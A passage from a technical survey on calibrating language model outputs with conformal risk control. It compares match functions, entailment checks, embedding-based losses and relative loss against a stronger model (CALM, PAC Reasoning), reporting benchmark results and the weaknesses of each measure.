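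The guarantee is that, on average over calibration sets, at least 90% of the edited answers contain no unsupported claim. It doesn't limit how much the editing removes, and an empty answer has a loss of 0. Wang, Duan and colleagues argue in *COIN* that the approach may delete many accurate claims and leave a vague response. Lee and colleagues point out another drawback, that someone has to label every claim in every calibration answer.

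### Error rates in three later systems

SAFER, COIN and CIC (Dong and Shinnou) all use match functions on free-form questions. COIN and CIC answer only when an uncertainty score is low enough, and they control the error rate among the answers given. The default score is semantic entropy computed from ten samples. SAFER returns a set of answers and controls the share of questions whose set contains no match. It has one limit for the sampling stage and another for the filtering stage. If the limits are a and b, the overall tolerance is a + b − ab, so two limits of 0.05 give 0.0975.

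All three studies tested their systems on TriviaQA and used a sentence-similarity cut-off as the main rule for deciding whether two answers matched. The observed error rates below are averages over repeated random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

| System | Similarity cut-off | Models | Tolerance | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.6 | five | 0.0975 | 0.077 to 0.089 |
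| COIN | 0.7 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.15 | 0.126 |
| CIC | 0.6 | seven | 0.10 | 0.086 to 0.092 |

SAFER also stayed within its tolerance of 0.2875 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, where its five models had error rates between 0.235 and 0.276. The COIN result in the table used half of the data for calibration. With only a tenth, the error rate fell to 0.102, because a smaller sample gives a looser bound and makes the system more conservative.

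A strict tolerance can be impossible to meet. At ε = 0.05, even with the exact binomial bound, Dong and Shinnou found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 data splits for Vicuna-7B and 34 of 100 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In such cases, the method reports that it cannot meet the target.

Two of the studies also changed the match rule. Wang and colleagues repeated the SAFER experiments with three other rules and a much looser tolerance of 0.525:

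| Dataset and model | ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | Two-way entailment | Verdict of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, OpenChat-3.5 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.048 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.173 |
| CoQA, OpenChat-3.5 | 0.135 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| CoQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.131 | 0.170 | 0.147 |

Every error rate is below the tolerance, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that SAFER is robust to the choice of rule. But a limit of 52.5% is hardly a demanding test of a system whose error rate is below 18%. The error rates themselves do change. For OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA, the rate under two-way entailment is nearly twice the rate under the language model's verdict. Two-way entailment gives the highest rate in all four rows, whereas the lowest comes from the language model in one row and from ROUGE-L in the other three. (Part of the difference may come from the answers themselves,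 because each rule leads to its own calibration and so to its own threshold.)

An earlier version of *COIN* (2025) reports similar checks. Average error rates stayed below the tolerance with two-way entailment as the test of correctness on TriviaQA, and with a language model's judgment on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions about images.

The theory predicts these results, since each study uses the same rule to grade its calibration and test answers. Each study confirms that errors, as its rule defines them, stay within the limit. These comparisons don't show which rule agrees best with a careful human reader.

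### Additions, omissions and near-matches

Entailment gives clear verdicts on some awkward answers, though not always useful ones. Take the question about 1975 again, with the reference "Gerald Ford was president in 1975":

| Answer | Answer entails reference | Reference entails answer | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was Gerald Ford | yes | yes | match |
| It was Gerald Ford, who took office in 1974 | yes | no | no match |
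| It was Gerald Ford, who won the 1972 election | yes | no | no match |
| It was someone called Ford | no | yes | no match |

The second answer adds a true detail and the third adds a false one, yet their rows are identical. Changing the direction of entailment can't distinguish them, because the reference doesn't include how Ford came to office. If the answer only has to entail the reference, a system could add a false statement to every reply without raising its measured risk. If entailment has to hold both ways, adding a true detail incurs the same loss as naming the wrong president, so the system will withhold informative answers. Conformal factuality can distinguish the two answers if its reference material covers the 1972 election, which a one-line answer key doesn't.

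The fourth answer is less specific than the reference. Whether that matters depends on what the user wanted to know, and even a logical definition leaves room for judgment here. One of the questions that Lee and colleagues present asks when the film about Benjamin Button came out. The reference gives 25 December 2008, and Alpaca-7B's answer gives only the year. A year does not entail a date, but Lee and colleagues mark the answer as correct, as many readers would. (The answer also calls the film *The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button*. The real title has "Case" in place of "Journey".)

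Near-matches cause a different problem. At the pace given in the earlier walking question, 40,000 steps take 353 minutes, or just under six hours. For most purposes, "about six hours" is close enough to both "just under six hours" and "just over six hours", but those two contradict each other. This can't happen under strict equivalence, because if A means exactly the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Any rule that tolerates small differences can break this pattern. With a cut-off of 0.7 on cosine similarity, for instance, A can match B and B can match C while the similarity of A and C is about zero.

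Semantic entropy depends on the order of the samples when matches form a chain, as when "about six hours" matches both "just under six hours" and "just over six hours" but those two don't match each other. A simple clustering procedure compares each new sample with the first member of each existing cluster. If "about six hours" comes first, the other two join its cluster and the entropy is 0, which suggests the model is certain. If "just under six hours" comes first, "about six hours" joins its cluster but "just over six hours" starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64. This makes the score less useful but does not invalidate the guarantee.

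The loss compares each answer only with the reference, so order doesn't matter, but the wording of the reference does. The wrong answer "just over six hours" will probably pass if the answer key contains "about six hours", but should fail if it contains "5 hours 53 minutes". Vague references reduce the measured risk without any change in the model.

### What a cut-off decides

A cut-off turns a graded score into a binary loss. With β = 0.7, an answer with a similarity of 0.69 costs as much as complete nonsense, while one with 0.71 costs as little as a perfect match. The tolerance limits how often errors may occur, but β determines how large a difference in meaning counts as an error. Suppose ten answers have these similarities to their references:

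0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64, 0.31.

The error rate is 10% with a cut-off of 0.6 and 40% with a cut-off of 0.7. An operator who tolerates an error rate of up to 10% would find the system acceptable at the first cut-off and very poor at the second.

A difference in cut-off may explain much of the gap between the error rates in two of the studies above. COIN and CIC were both tested with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on TriviaQA. With a cut-off of 0.6, Dong and Shinnou found that 8.8% of all the model's answers were wrong, so at a tolerance of 0.10 the system could answer practically every question. With a cut-off of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.23, Wang, Duan and colleagues found an error rate of 19.1% among the answers that COIN accepted. Both studies also tested the model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset that needs no match function, where its error rates were almost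 the same, at 16.8% and 16.5%. The prompts, sampled questions or similarity models used on TriviaQA may also have differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Entailment classifiers and yes-or-no prompts involve the same choice, even if nobody sets a numerical cut-off. A classifier computes a probability for each of its three labels, and a rule converts them into a verdict. Lee and colleagues, for example, score a pair by one minus the probability of contradiction. A neutral pair can score highly, so the cut-off determines whether an answer must support the reference or merely avoid contradicting it. When a language model replies "Correct" or "Wrong", the standard depends on its training and the wording of the prompt.

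Operators should preferably report their match rule with some example pairs that fall just above and just below the cut-off β. Reading such pairs is also a sensible way to choose β, as long as they come from outside the calibration set. Alternatively, the designer could drop the cut-off and use one minus the similarity as a graded loss, so that some mismatches count as worse than others.

### Short answers and long ones

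Match functions work best on short factual answers because such answers usually make one claim, so checking that claim against the reference grades nearly the whole answer. The experiments use answers similar to these. COIN limited free-form answers to 32 tokens, perhaps 25 English words, and SAFER limited them to 36 tokens on TriviaQA and CoQA. Replies to Temporal Sequences questions were longer, but each question still had one short answer that a reader could pick out of the paragraph.

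Longer answers are less likely to match the reference completely, because each claim is another chance to disagree. If an answer makes 20 claims, and each has an independent 98% chance of agreeing with the reference, the whole answer agrees only 67% of the time. A strict rule then rejects a third of the answers for one or two small discrepancies. A lenient rule accepts them, but also accepts answers whose one discrepancy is serious. Both rules only accept or reject, so an answer that is mostly right can't get partial credit.

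Agreement among samples also becomes less informative. If a model writes ten stories about a lighthouse keeper, no two will mean the same. The semantic entropy is then 2.30 for this prompt and for nearly every other request for a story, whether the stories are good or bad. Any threshold on it therefore makes the system answer nearly all such requests or almost none.

The Power BI question shows the limits of using a single reference. One good reply might add a login step to the script, while another might replace the script with Microsoft's own export service. Both would solve the user's problem, but they don't mean the same thing, and neither entails the other. If the reference contains the first solution, a narrow match function gives the second a loss of 1. A broad one would accept both, but only if the grader can work out that the second solution is good, and the reference was supposed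 to make that judgment unnecessary.

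## Measuring distance in meaning with embeddings

An embedding loss measures how far apart two answers are in meaning, on a graded scale rather than the yes or no of a match function. It is computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that a model assigns to texts. For example, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to turn each question into 1,024 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have nearby vectors.

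The embedding model splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding text. It then averages these vectors or keeps only the last one, which gives a single vector for the whole text. Training determines which texts get nearby vectors. In contrastive training, each example contains a text, a partner that should be near it (such as a paraphrase) and other texts that should not. Training adjusts the model until the partner is nearer than the others.

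Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and the embedding loss is one minus that:

ℓ = 1 − (v·w) / (|v||w|).

For v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Doubling v to (6, 8) leaves the loss unchanged because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

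*PAC Reasoning* calls this a semantic loss and computes it with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. (It has nothing to do with the older "semantic loss" that penalizes a neural network during training for violating logical constraints.)

### Range and scale

Embedding loss takes little compute because the embedding model processes each answer once, and comparing two answers then takes a few thousand multiplications. It also doesn't require an answer key, since any text can be the reference, including another model's answer.

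The loss runs from 0, when two vectors point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that cosine similarities between texts fall between 0 and 1 in practice, which would keep the loss at or below 1. But a finite-sample proof needs a limit that always holds. Using a range of 2 instead of 1 doubles Hoeffding's margin from 0.071 to 0.141 for 300 calibration queries and α = 0.05, and conformal risk control has to add an imaginary loss of 2 instead of 1.

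One remedy is to clip the loss, counting anything above 1 as 1. The guarantee then covers the clipped loss, which differs from the original only for pairs with negative cosine similarity. Halving the loss also brings it into the range from 0 to 1, but the operator must then halve ε too, so halving has no benefit. The normal approximation doesn't need a range. However, *PAC Reasoning* also gives a bound on the average loss over a finite batch of test queries, and this bound depends on the range. For a batch of 300 and an allowance of 0.05 above ε, the bound adds 0.22 to the failure probability if the range has width 1, and 0.69 if it has width 2.

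The scale is a bigger problem because it depends on the embedding model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between random pairs of texts for 19 models. The table converts five of these averages into losses.

| Embedding model | Cosine similarity of random pairs | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
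| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.304 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.984 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, a system could answer every question with a random sentence and still pass if distance is measured with GPT-2 or RoBERTa-base. These are language models that were not trained to compare texts, but even E5-large, a dedicated embedding model, has a very different distance scale from all-mpnet-base.

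High similarities are therefore easy to misread. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.99 for every language model it tested, and describes this as near-perfect alignment in the embedding space of RoBERTa-large. But RoBERTa-base gives random pairs a similarity of 0.954, so much of that agreement probably comes from the embedding model. Scores can also be close together when texts share a subject. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports a usual spread of only 0.05 to 0.10, even when the texts express opposite sentiments.

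A value of ε thus means little unless the operator names the embedding model. Preferably, the operator also gives the typical loss of a paraphrase and of an unrelated answer. Rankings of distances are more consistent across embedding models than raw distances. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used three embedding models to measure how differently 38 language models respond to the same prompts. Correlations between the resulting rankings of the 703 pairs of language models ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. Each of those distances summarizes many responses, though, so agreement about single answers may be weaker.

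### What cosine similarity measures

The argument for embedding loss is roughly that the closer two answers are in meaning, the closer their vectors are. By this reasoning, an answer whose vector is far from that of a good answer lacks some of what makes the good answer good, and the distance measures how much.

There is decent evidence that embedding distance is related to difference in meaning. STS-B is a dataset of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Across the ten models whose vectors were well spread out, Parupudi found an average rank correlation of 0.857 between cosine similarity and these ratings. An embedding loss will usually be high if an answer is about the wrong subject.

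However, the ratings give credit for a shared subject. On the STS scale, rescaled to 0–1, a pair of sentences scores 0.6 if they are "roughly equivalent" but important information differs or is missing. In a sentence about a medicine, that information could be the dose. A model can therefore agree closely with these ratings and still be poor at detecting whether an answer is right.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more theoretical objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, which studies linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model gives each user and each film a vector, and predicts the user's interest from their dot product. Suppose two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the predictions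 stay the same, but the films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.8. Under one common training objective, nothing in the data favours either version. Another objective settles the scaling, but the resulting similarities may still not match what people mean by similar.

Steck and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. As a remedy, they suggest training on cosine similarity directly. Most dedicated text embedding models already do this, so the proof applies less to them. However, these models' cosine similarities still reflect what the training examples treated as similar, and those examples often come from search, where sharing a subject matters a great deal.

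Replacing the cosine with another formula doesn't help much either. Parupudi compared 19 simple measures. The best alternative improved the rank correlation by an average of 0.055 for the nine models that concentrate their variance in a few directions, and by 0.001 for the ten that spread it more evenly. The remaining errors of a good embedding model therefore come from its vectors.

### Different facts, similar vectors

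Adding "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning while leaving nearly all of its words in place. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight embedding models on sentences from STS-B, including "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Its partner in the dataset says that a polar bear study may boost the fight against obesity, and human raters gave the pair a similarity score of 0.96. With bge-base-en-v1.5, the partner has a loss of 0.12, but the negated version of the original sentence has a lower loss, 0.04.

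Across the dataset, the models did better than this example suggests. When people rated a pair above 0.8, the sentence was closer to its partner than to its own negation in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases, and for pairs rated below 0.2, it was closer in 99%. That last result is reasonable for search, but a loss based on these distances would penalize a confident denial of the truth less than an irrelevant remark, even though the denial might do the user more harm.

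The same thing happens with reference answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) embedded a reference answer, its negation and a model's response. The reference and the response were the most similar pair, followed by the reference and its negation.

Changing a single fact has a similar effect. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) took correct answers to factual questions and changed only the key fact, for example replacing Paris with Madrid as the capital of France. Across 1,000 pairs of original and altered answers, a general-purpose embedding model gave an average cosine similarity of 0.91, or a loss of 0.09.

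Errors other than swapped names can also receive high similarity scores. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) compares hypotheses that a language model extracted from papers with ones that people had identified. One wrong extraction has a similarity of 0.875 to the correct hypothesis because both mention a covert influence on participants. The best cut-off the paper found, 0.89, rejects that extraction, but using this cut-off gave an F1 score of only 0.72 against hand labels.

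Longer answers make the problem worse because one error takes up a smaller share of the text. In a full solution to the earlier walking question, an arithmetic slip in the last line might turn 353 minutes into 533 and leave every sentence about pace and distance unchanged. If the embedding averages over tokens, the wrong number accounts for one or two of perhaps a hundred, although the final number is the only part the user needs. Likewise, a repaired Power BI script might differ from a broken one by a single character.

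### Same facts, different vectors

A good loss should also stay small when a change of wording is harmless. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested both requirements at once by having a language model rewrite thousands of passages in two ways. One version kept every fact but changed the style, and was usually much longer. The other kept nearly every word but changed one fact, such as a number, a name or the order of events. In one example, the model replaced magnesium with beryllium.

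On 8,327 test passages, an embedding model with 80 million parameters gave these averages:

| Version of the passage | Cosine similarity to the original | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|
| One fact changed, wording kept | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Facts kept, style and length changed | 0.827 | 0.173 |

The version with the wrong fact was closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. If the original passages were used as reference answers, a system that always introduced an error would easily pass at ε = 0.05, and a system that always kept to the facts would fail.

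This test is deliberately hard. The faithful versions averaged 574 words and the originals 116, and few people would call a fivefold expansion an equally good answer. Length contributed to the result, since the gap between the two versions was nearly twice as large for the longest rewrites as for the shortest. But even among the shortest quarter of rewrites, the wrong version was closer to the original by 0.119 on average. Adeola also tested the model on an existing collection of texts rewritten in different styles. Versions of the same text had an average similarity of 0.79, so the style changes alone lowered similarity by about 0.21.

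Embedding models also process only a limited number of tokens, 1,024 in this case, so an error beyond the limit has no effect on the loss. Newer models can process more, up to 32,000 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, which is enough for nearly any answer.

Even if an embedding tracked facts perfectly, distance would be a poor measure of lost quality on open-ended tasks, because good answers may differ in substance. The two working Power BI solutions described earlier should have different vectors because they differ in meaning, but the user loses nothing by getting one instead of the other. Two good stories about a lighthouse keeper may be even further apart, and a dull imitation of the first may be closer to it than the second good story is.

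Similarity scores can mislead comparisons of whole systems in the same way. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compared the answers of three language models to medical questions. GPT-4 had the highest average semantic similarity and Gemini the lowest, though the difference was small (0.53 versus 0.49). Yet Gemini was the most factually consistent of the three, scoring about twice as high as GPT-4 on that measure.

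### Detecting hallucinations with embeddings

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) combines embeddings with conformal calibration to detect hallucinations in systems that retrieve documents and have a language model answer from them. A hallucination here is an answer that the documents don't support. The detector averages three scores: the answer's embedding loss against the closest document, a score from an entailment classifier, and a score that counts words with no similar word in the documents.

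The detector then needs a threshold. Sinha collected several hundred known hallucinations per dataset and set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of new ones. If the score doesn't distinguish hallucinations from faithful answers well, the detector also flags faithful answers.

| Dataset | Hallucinated answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | taken from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
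| WikiBio | written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | written by six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

A detector that flagged answers at random would have to flag 95% of the faithful ones to catch 95% of the hallucinations. The score therefore did little or no better than chance on RAGTruth and HaluEval. A detector using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large also flagged 100% of the faithful answers in HaluEval. When the target was lowered to catching 80% of hallucinations, the combined detector still flagged 90% of the faithful answers, which is worse than the 80% expected by chance.

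The conformal guarantee held on all four datasets, apart from shortfalls of half a percentage point that sampling can explain. The guarantee covers only whether hallucinations are caught, so a detector that flags every answer would also meet it.

The swapped answers in Natural Questions were easy to catch because they belonged to other questions, and their average score was more than four times that of the faithful answers. In HaluEval, hallucinated answers averaged 0.332 and faithful ones 0.302. Sinha checked 30 examples by hand and classed 87% of the hallucinations as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. A designer who tests an embedding loss on randomly swapped answers will therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

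About 92% of the WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, so the 50% figure depends on only a handful of faithful ones. HaluEval asked ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers and kept the hardest, so its errors aren't typical of ordinary use. The study also compares answers with source documents, whereas a loss would normally compare them with another answer, which is closer in length and form. That might help, but the near-copies in Adeola's test were as long as the originals, and the altered facts still barely changed the measured distance.

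### Newer models and entailment checks

Some newer models make fewer of these errors, so defenders of embedding loss can argue that the errors are failures of particular models. One of Cao's tests uses double negatives and antonyms and asks a model to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would score 33%. Two older sentence models scored about that. The eight newer ones averaged 59%, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which is built on a large language model, scored 82%. Size alone doesn't explain that score, since another 7-billion-parameter model got only 59%.

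Existing models can also improve without retraining. Cao estimated how much each coordinate helps place a paraphrase closer to the original sentence than a negation, and gave the helpful coordinates more weight. With 200 training examples, the average accuracy of the eight models rose from 59% to 74%, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct reached 87%. On the simpler negations from STS-B, a similar adjustment raised accuracy from 77% to 82% but lowered the correlation with human ratings by about one percentage point.

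Adeola instead retrained the small embedding model on 66,610 passages, each with its two rewritten versions. The share of test cases in which the faithful version was closer rose from 0.4% to 29%, but the wrong version was still closer most of the time. Retraining also made the model worse at assessing summaries. It penalizes omissions, so it places a fair summary far from its source, and the correlation between similarity and expert ratings of a summary's factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

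Including the question also looks promising, because it determines which part of an answer matters. If the question asks for a capital, for example, the important word is "Paris". A general embedding model lacks this information, so Hoche and colleagues trained a model that takes both the question and the answer as input. They sampled several answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger model mark them against the reference answer. Training then pulled correct answers to the same question together and pushed incorrect ones away. Using this model in existing measures of uncertainty improved them in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

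This training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That holds when the question asks for a country's capital, but a debugging question can have several different correct solutions, and the training would teach the model to place them close together. If nobody can judge which answers are correct, the training has no usable examples. The reported gains are also in uncertainty scores on questions with reference answers, so they don't show that the similarities would make a good loss for open-ended questions.

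Entailment checks can mistake a harmless difference in form for a difference in meaning, which is the opposite of embeddings' weakness. Hoche and colleagues gave entailment classifiers pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the capital. The average score was 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equivalent. In Sinha's tests on hallucinations in HaluEval, a single classifier did no better than embeddings. A calibrated combination of two classifiers did better than chance, catching 93% of hallucinations, but it also flagged 57% of faithful answers.

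A language model that read the document and the answer did much better, flagging 7% of faithful answers. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations because it wasn't calibrated to catch 95%, but embeddings tuned to catch the same 67% still flagged about 78% of the faithful answers.

A designer could also combine the methods, for example by setting the loss to 1 when a classifier finds a contradiction and using the embedding loss otherwise. The combined loss is bounded if the embedding loss is clipped. It would catch some negations that embeddings miss, but it would still penalize a good answer that differs from the reference. None of the tests above covers Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the model used in *PAC Reasoning*, which may well handle altered facts better than the small model Adeola tested. An operator can check this by changing one fact in each of several calibration answers and computing the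 loss.

### The geometry of several answers

Embeddings can also help when there is no reference answer to compare with. If a system samples several answers to one question, an answer far from the others is suspect. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, turn this into a score. They scale every vector to length 1 and compute all pairwise cosine similarities, which form a table known as a Gram matrix. The "interaction energy" of answer i is

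e(i) = √(Σⱼ cos²θᵢⱼ),

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between answers i and j, and the sum includes the answer itself. With n answers, the energy is √n if all the vectors are parallel and 1 if answer i is perpendicular to all the others. The atypicality score is 1 − e(i)/√n.

Suppose three answers have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first two have energy √2 and the third has energy 1, so their atypicality scores are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.42. (Because the formula squares the cosines, a vector pointing in exactly the opposite direction would count as full agreement.)

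On its own, this score supports only a guarantee that a new answer will fall within the accepted range of typicality with at least the chosen probability. Typical answers can still be wrong, as when a model repeats the same mistake, so Pang and colleagues add a step that uses graded answers from past questions. For each past batch, they find the lowest cut-off at which filtering by energy achieves some goal, such as a lower typical error among the answers that remain. With 99 batches and a failure probability of 0.1, they use the 90th smallest of these cut-offs. The filter then achieves the goal on the next batch with probability at least 0.9, provided the batches are exchangeable.

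*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, uses the score for conformal risk control. Its loss is a graded version of the one used in conformal abstention, and a score such as the energy determines whether the system uses the answer. The embedding geometry thus provides the uncertainty score, and a bad answer must be defined separately.

The researchers graded answers with BERTScore, which compares an answer with reference answers through the embeddings of their individual words. The grader and the uncertainty score may therefore share a bias, as word overlap and answer length do. The researchers also added artificial outliers to the sampled answers, and these are probably easier to spot than a plausible wrong answer.

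The averages from Adeola's test suggest that filtering by atypicality could fail on subtler errors. Suppose nine of ten sampled answers are identical and correct. If the tenth is a near-copy with one wrong fact, at a similarity of 0.992 to the others, its atypicality is 0.007. If the tenth is instead a correct answer in a different style, at a similarity of 0.827, its atypicality is 0.154. Any threshold that removed the wrong answer would also remove the correct one. Grades based on embeddings might miss this problem. Careful human grades on the calibration set would expose it, and the system would then have to abstain more often to meet its tolerance.

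## Measuring loss against a stronger model's answer

Match functions and embedding losses both compare an answer with a reference, and most open-ended queries come without one. A stronger model can supply it. Relative loss measures an answer y against another model's answer to the same query, f(x), instead of against the truth:

relative loss = ℓ(y, f(x)).

Here ℓ can be any bounded comparison of two texts, such as a match function or an embedding loss. The operator can calibrate with queries alone, without an answer key or human grades, because running f on the queries produces the references.

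Relative loss also ensures that at least one setting meets the risk limit. When the system returns f's answer, that answer is its own reference and has a loss of 0, so a system that sends every query to f has zero risk. A loss based on the truth doesn't guarantee this. For example, *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) routes multiple-choice questions between a small Qwen3 model and a large one, and limits the share of wrong final answers to ε. If the large model itself gets more than ε of the questions wrong, sending it every question won't meet the limit. Relative loss avoids this problem only because it doesn't count the large model's mistakes.

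### Early exits within one model

The idea comes from attempts to make a single model faster. In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) let a model stop after some of its layers on easy inputs, while guaranteeing a chosen degree of agreement with the full model. They worked on classification and regression, where the outputs are easy to compare because they are labels or numbers. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to generated text with a method called CALM.

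A language model normally uses all its layers to generate each token (eight layers in CALM's main experiments). CALM checks the model's confidence after each layer, for example by measuring the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the model outputs the most likely token and skips the remaining layers. Changing a word early in a text can alter everything after it, so in some settings the threshold starts high and falls as the text gets longer. At a threshold of 1, the system behaves exactly like the full model.

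The operator chooses between two constraints on the finished text. Textual consistency limits its distance from the text that the full model would have written:

E[D(early text, full text)] ≤ ε.

This is a bound on relative loss, and as Google Research's *Accelerating text generation with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM)* points out, it requires no labelled data. Risk consistency does require reference texts written by people. It limits how much worse the early text does against them than the full text does:

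E[R(early text, references)] ≤ E[R(full text, references)] + ε.

Using more layers doesn't always bring the text closer to its target, so Schuster and colleagues set the threshold by fixed-sequence testing, which doesn't require the loss to be monotone.

Schuster and colleagues warn that textual consistency may be stricter than necessary when several outputs are acceptable. Their results on summarizing news articles suggest how much stricter it may be. For both constraints, they measured similarity with ROUGE-L, set the failure probability to 0.05, and used 50 random splits of the data.

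| Constraint | ε | Layers used per token (of 8) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual consistency | 0.10 | 5.73 | 1.41× |
| Textual consistency | 0.25 | 2.62 | 2.57× |
| Risk consistency | 0.02 | 3.75 | 1.96× |
| Risk consistency | 0.05 | 1.73 | 3.53× |

At 1.73 layers per token, the summaries could not pass a limit of 0.25 on their distance from the full model's summaries, yet they lost less than 0.05 against the human references. Most of the distance from the full model apparently did no measurable harm. (ROUGE-L is a crude way to grade a summary, so some harm may have gone unnoticed.)

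In a similar experiment, the full model scored only about 0.38 on ROUGE-L against the references, a loss of about 0.62. An absolute loss limit of 0.05 would therefore be practically impossible to meet, but a limit on the increase in loss over the full model is easy to meet.

### A fast model backed by a thinking model

*PAC Reasoning* applies relative loss to a pair of models. The reference comes from a thinking model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A fast model answers directly and costs much less to run. As in the customer-service example, the user receives the fast model's answer if that answer's uncertainty score is below a threshold u, and the thinking model's answer otherwise.

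The study tries two uncertainty scores. One is 1 minus the average probability that the fast model assigned to the tokens it wrote. For the other, the fast model gives ten estimates of the probability that its answer is correct, and the score is 1 minus their average. These estimates tend to cluster at a few values, so a small change in u can affect many queries at once, and the results varied more between runs than with the first score.

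The operator chooses the largest u at which an upper bound on the relative loss is at most ε. Any query that goes to the thinking model has a loss of 0. In the main experiments, the bound is the average calibration loss plus a margin from the normal approximation.

The thinking model's answers are the main expense of calibration, so the method can work from a sample of them. The operator repeatedly draws a calibration query at random and flips a coin. On heads, the thinking model answers the query and the loss counts double. On tails, the draw counts as 0. The doubling makes up for the tails, so the average is correct in expectation. With 450 calibration queries and 900 draws, the thinking model would have to answer only about 285 different queries. (The margin covers the luck of these draws but not the luck of which 450 queries the operator started with, which affects the confidence level.)

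*PAC Reasoning* uses two losses. For open-ended tasks it uses the embedding loss between the fast answer and the thinking model's answer. For verifiable tasks it uses a 0–1 loss that counts only the errors the thinking model avoided:

ℓ = 1 if the fast answer is wrong and the thinking model's answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

This second loss still needs an answer key. It is the binary version of CALM's risk consistency, since it compares how the two models do against the truth rather than comparing their texts. Whenever the system gives a wrong answer, either the thinking model was wrong too or the loss is 1, so the system's error rate is at most the thinking model's error rate plus the risk. If the thinking model is right 96% of the time and the risk is at most ε = 0.05, the system is right at least 91% of the time.

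### Results on Arena-Hard

The main experiments in *PAC Reasoning* pair Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, two models of the same size and family. For Arena-Hard, the researchers randomly split 750 prompts into 450 for calibration and 300 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, so the test presumably included a good deal of creative writing.

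With the score based on token probabilities and a tolerance of 0.08 on embedding loss, the mean loss was about 0.06. The system escalated about 20% of the prompts and used about 40% fewer tokens than the thinking model alone. The saving was below 80% because the fast model answers every prompt, including the escalated ones. These figures imply that a fast answer took roughly 40% as many tokens as a thinking one.

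Escalated prompts have a loss of 0, so the whole average comes from the 80% of prompts where the user received the fast answer. The loss on those prompts averaged 0.06/0.8 = 0.075.

The loss also stayed below the tolerance with a pair of models based on Llama-3.1-8B, and with the Qwen pair on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. These results confirm that the calibration limits the embedding loss as intended. They don't show whether an embedding loss of 0.075 is a large or small drop in answer quality, and Arena-Hard has no answer key to check this against.

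### Checking accuracy on mathematics and logic

Two other benchmarks in the study, MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) and ZebraLogic (1,000 logic puzzles), do have answer keys. The researchers calibrated the system with embedding loss on both, as they had on Arena-Hard, and measured how many final answers were right. On both benchmarks, the system was more accurate than the fast model alone.

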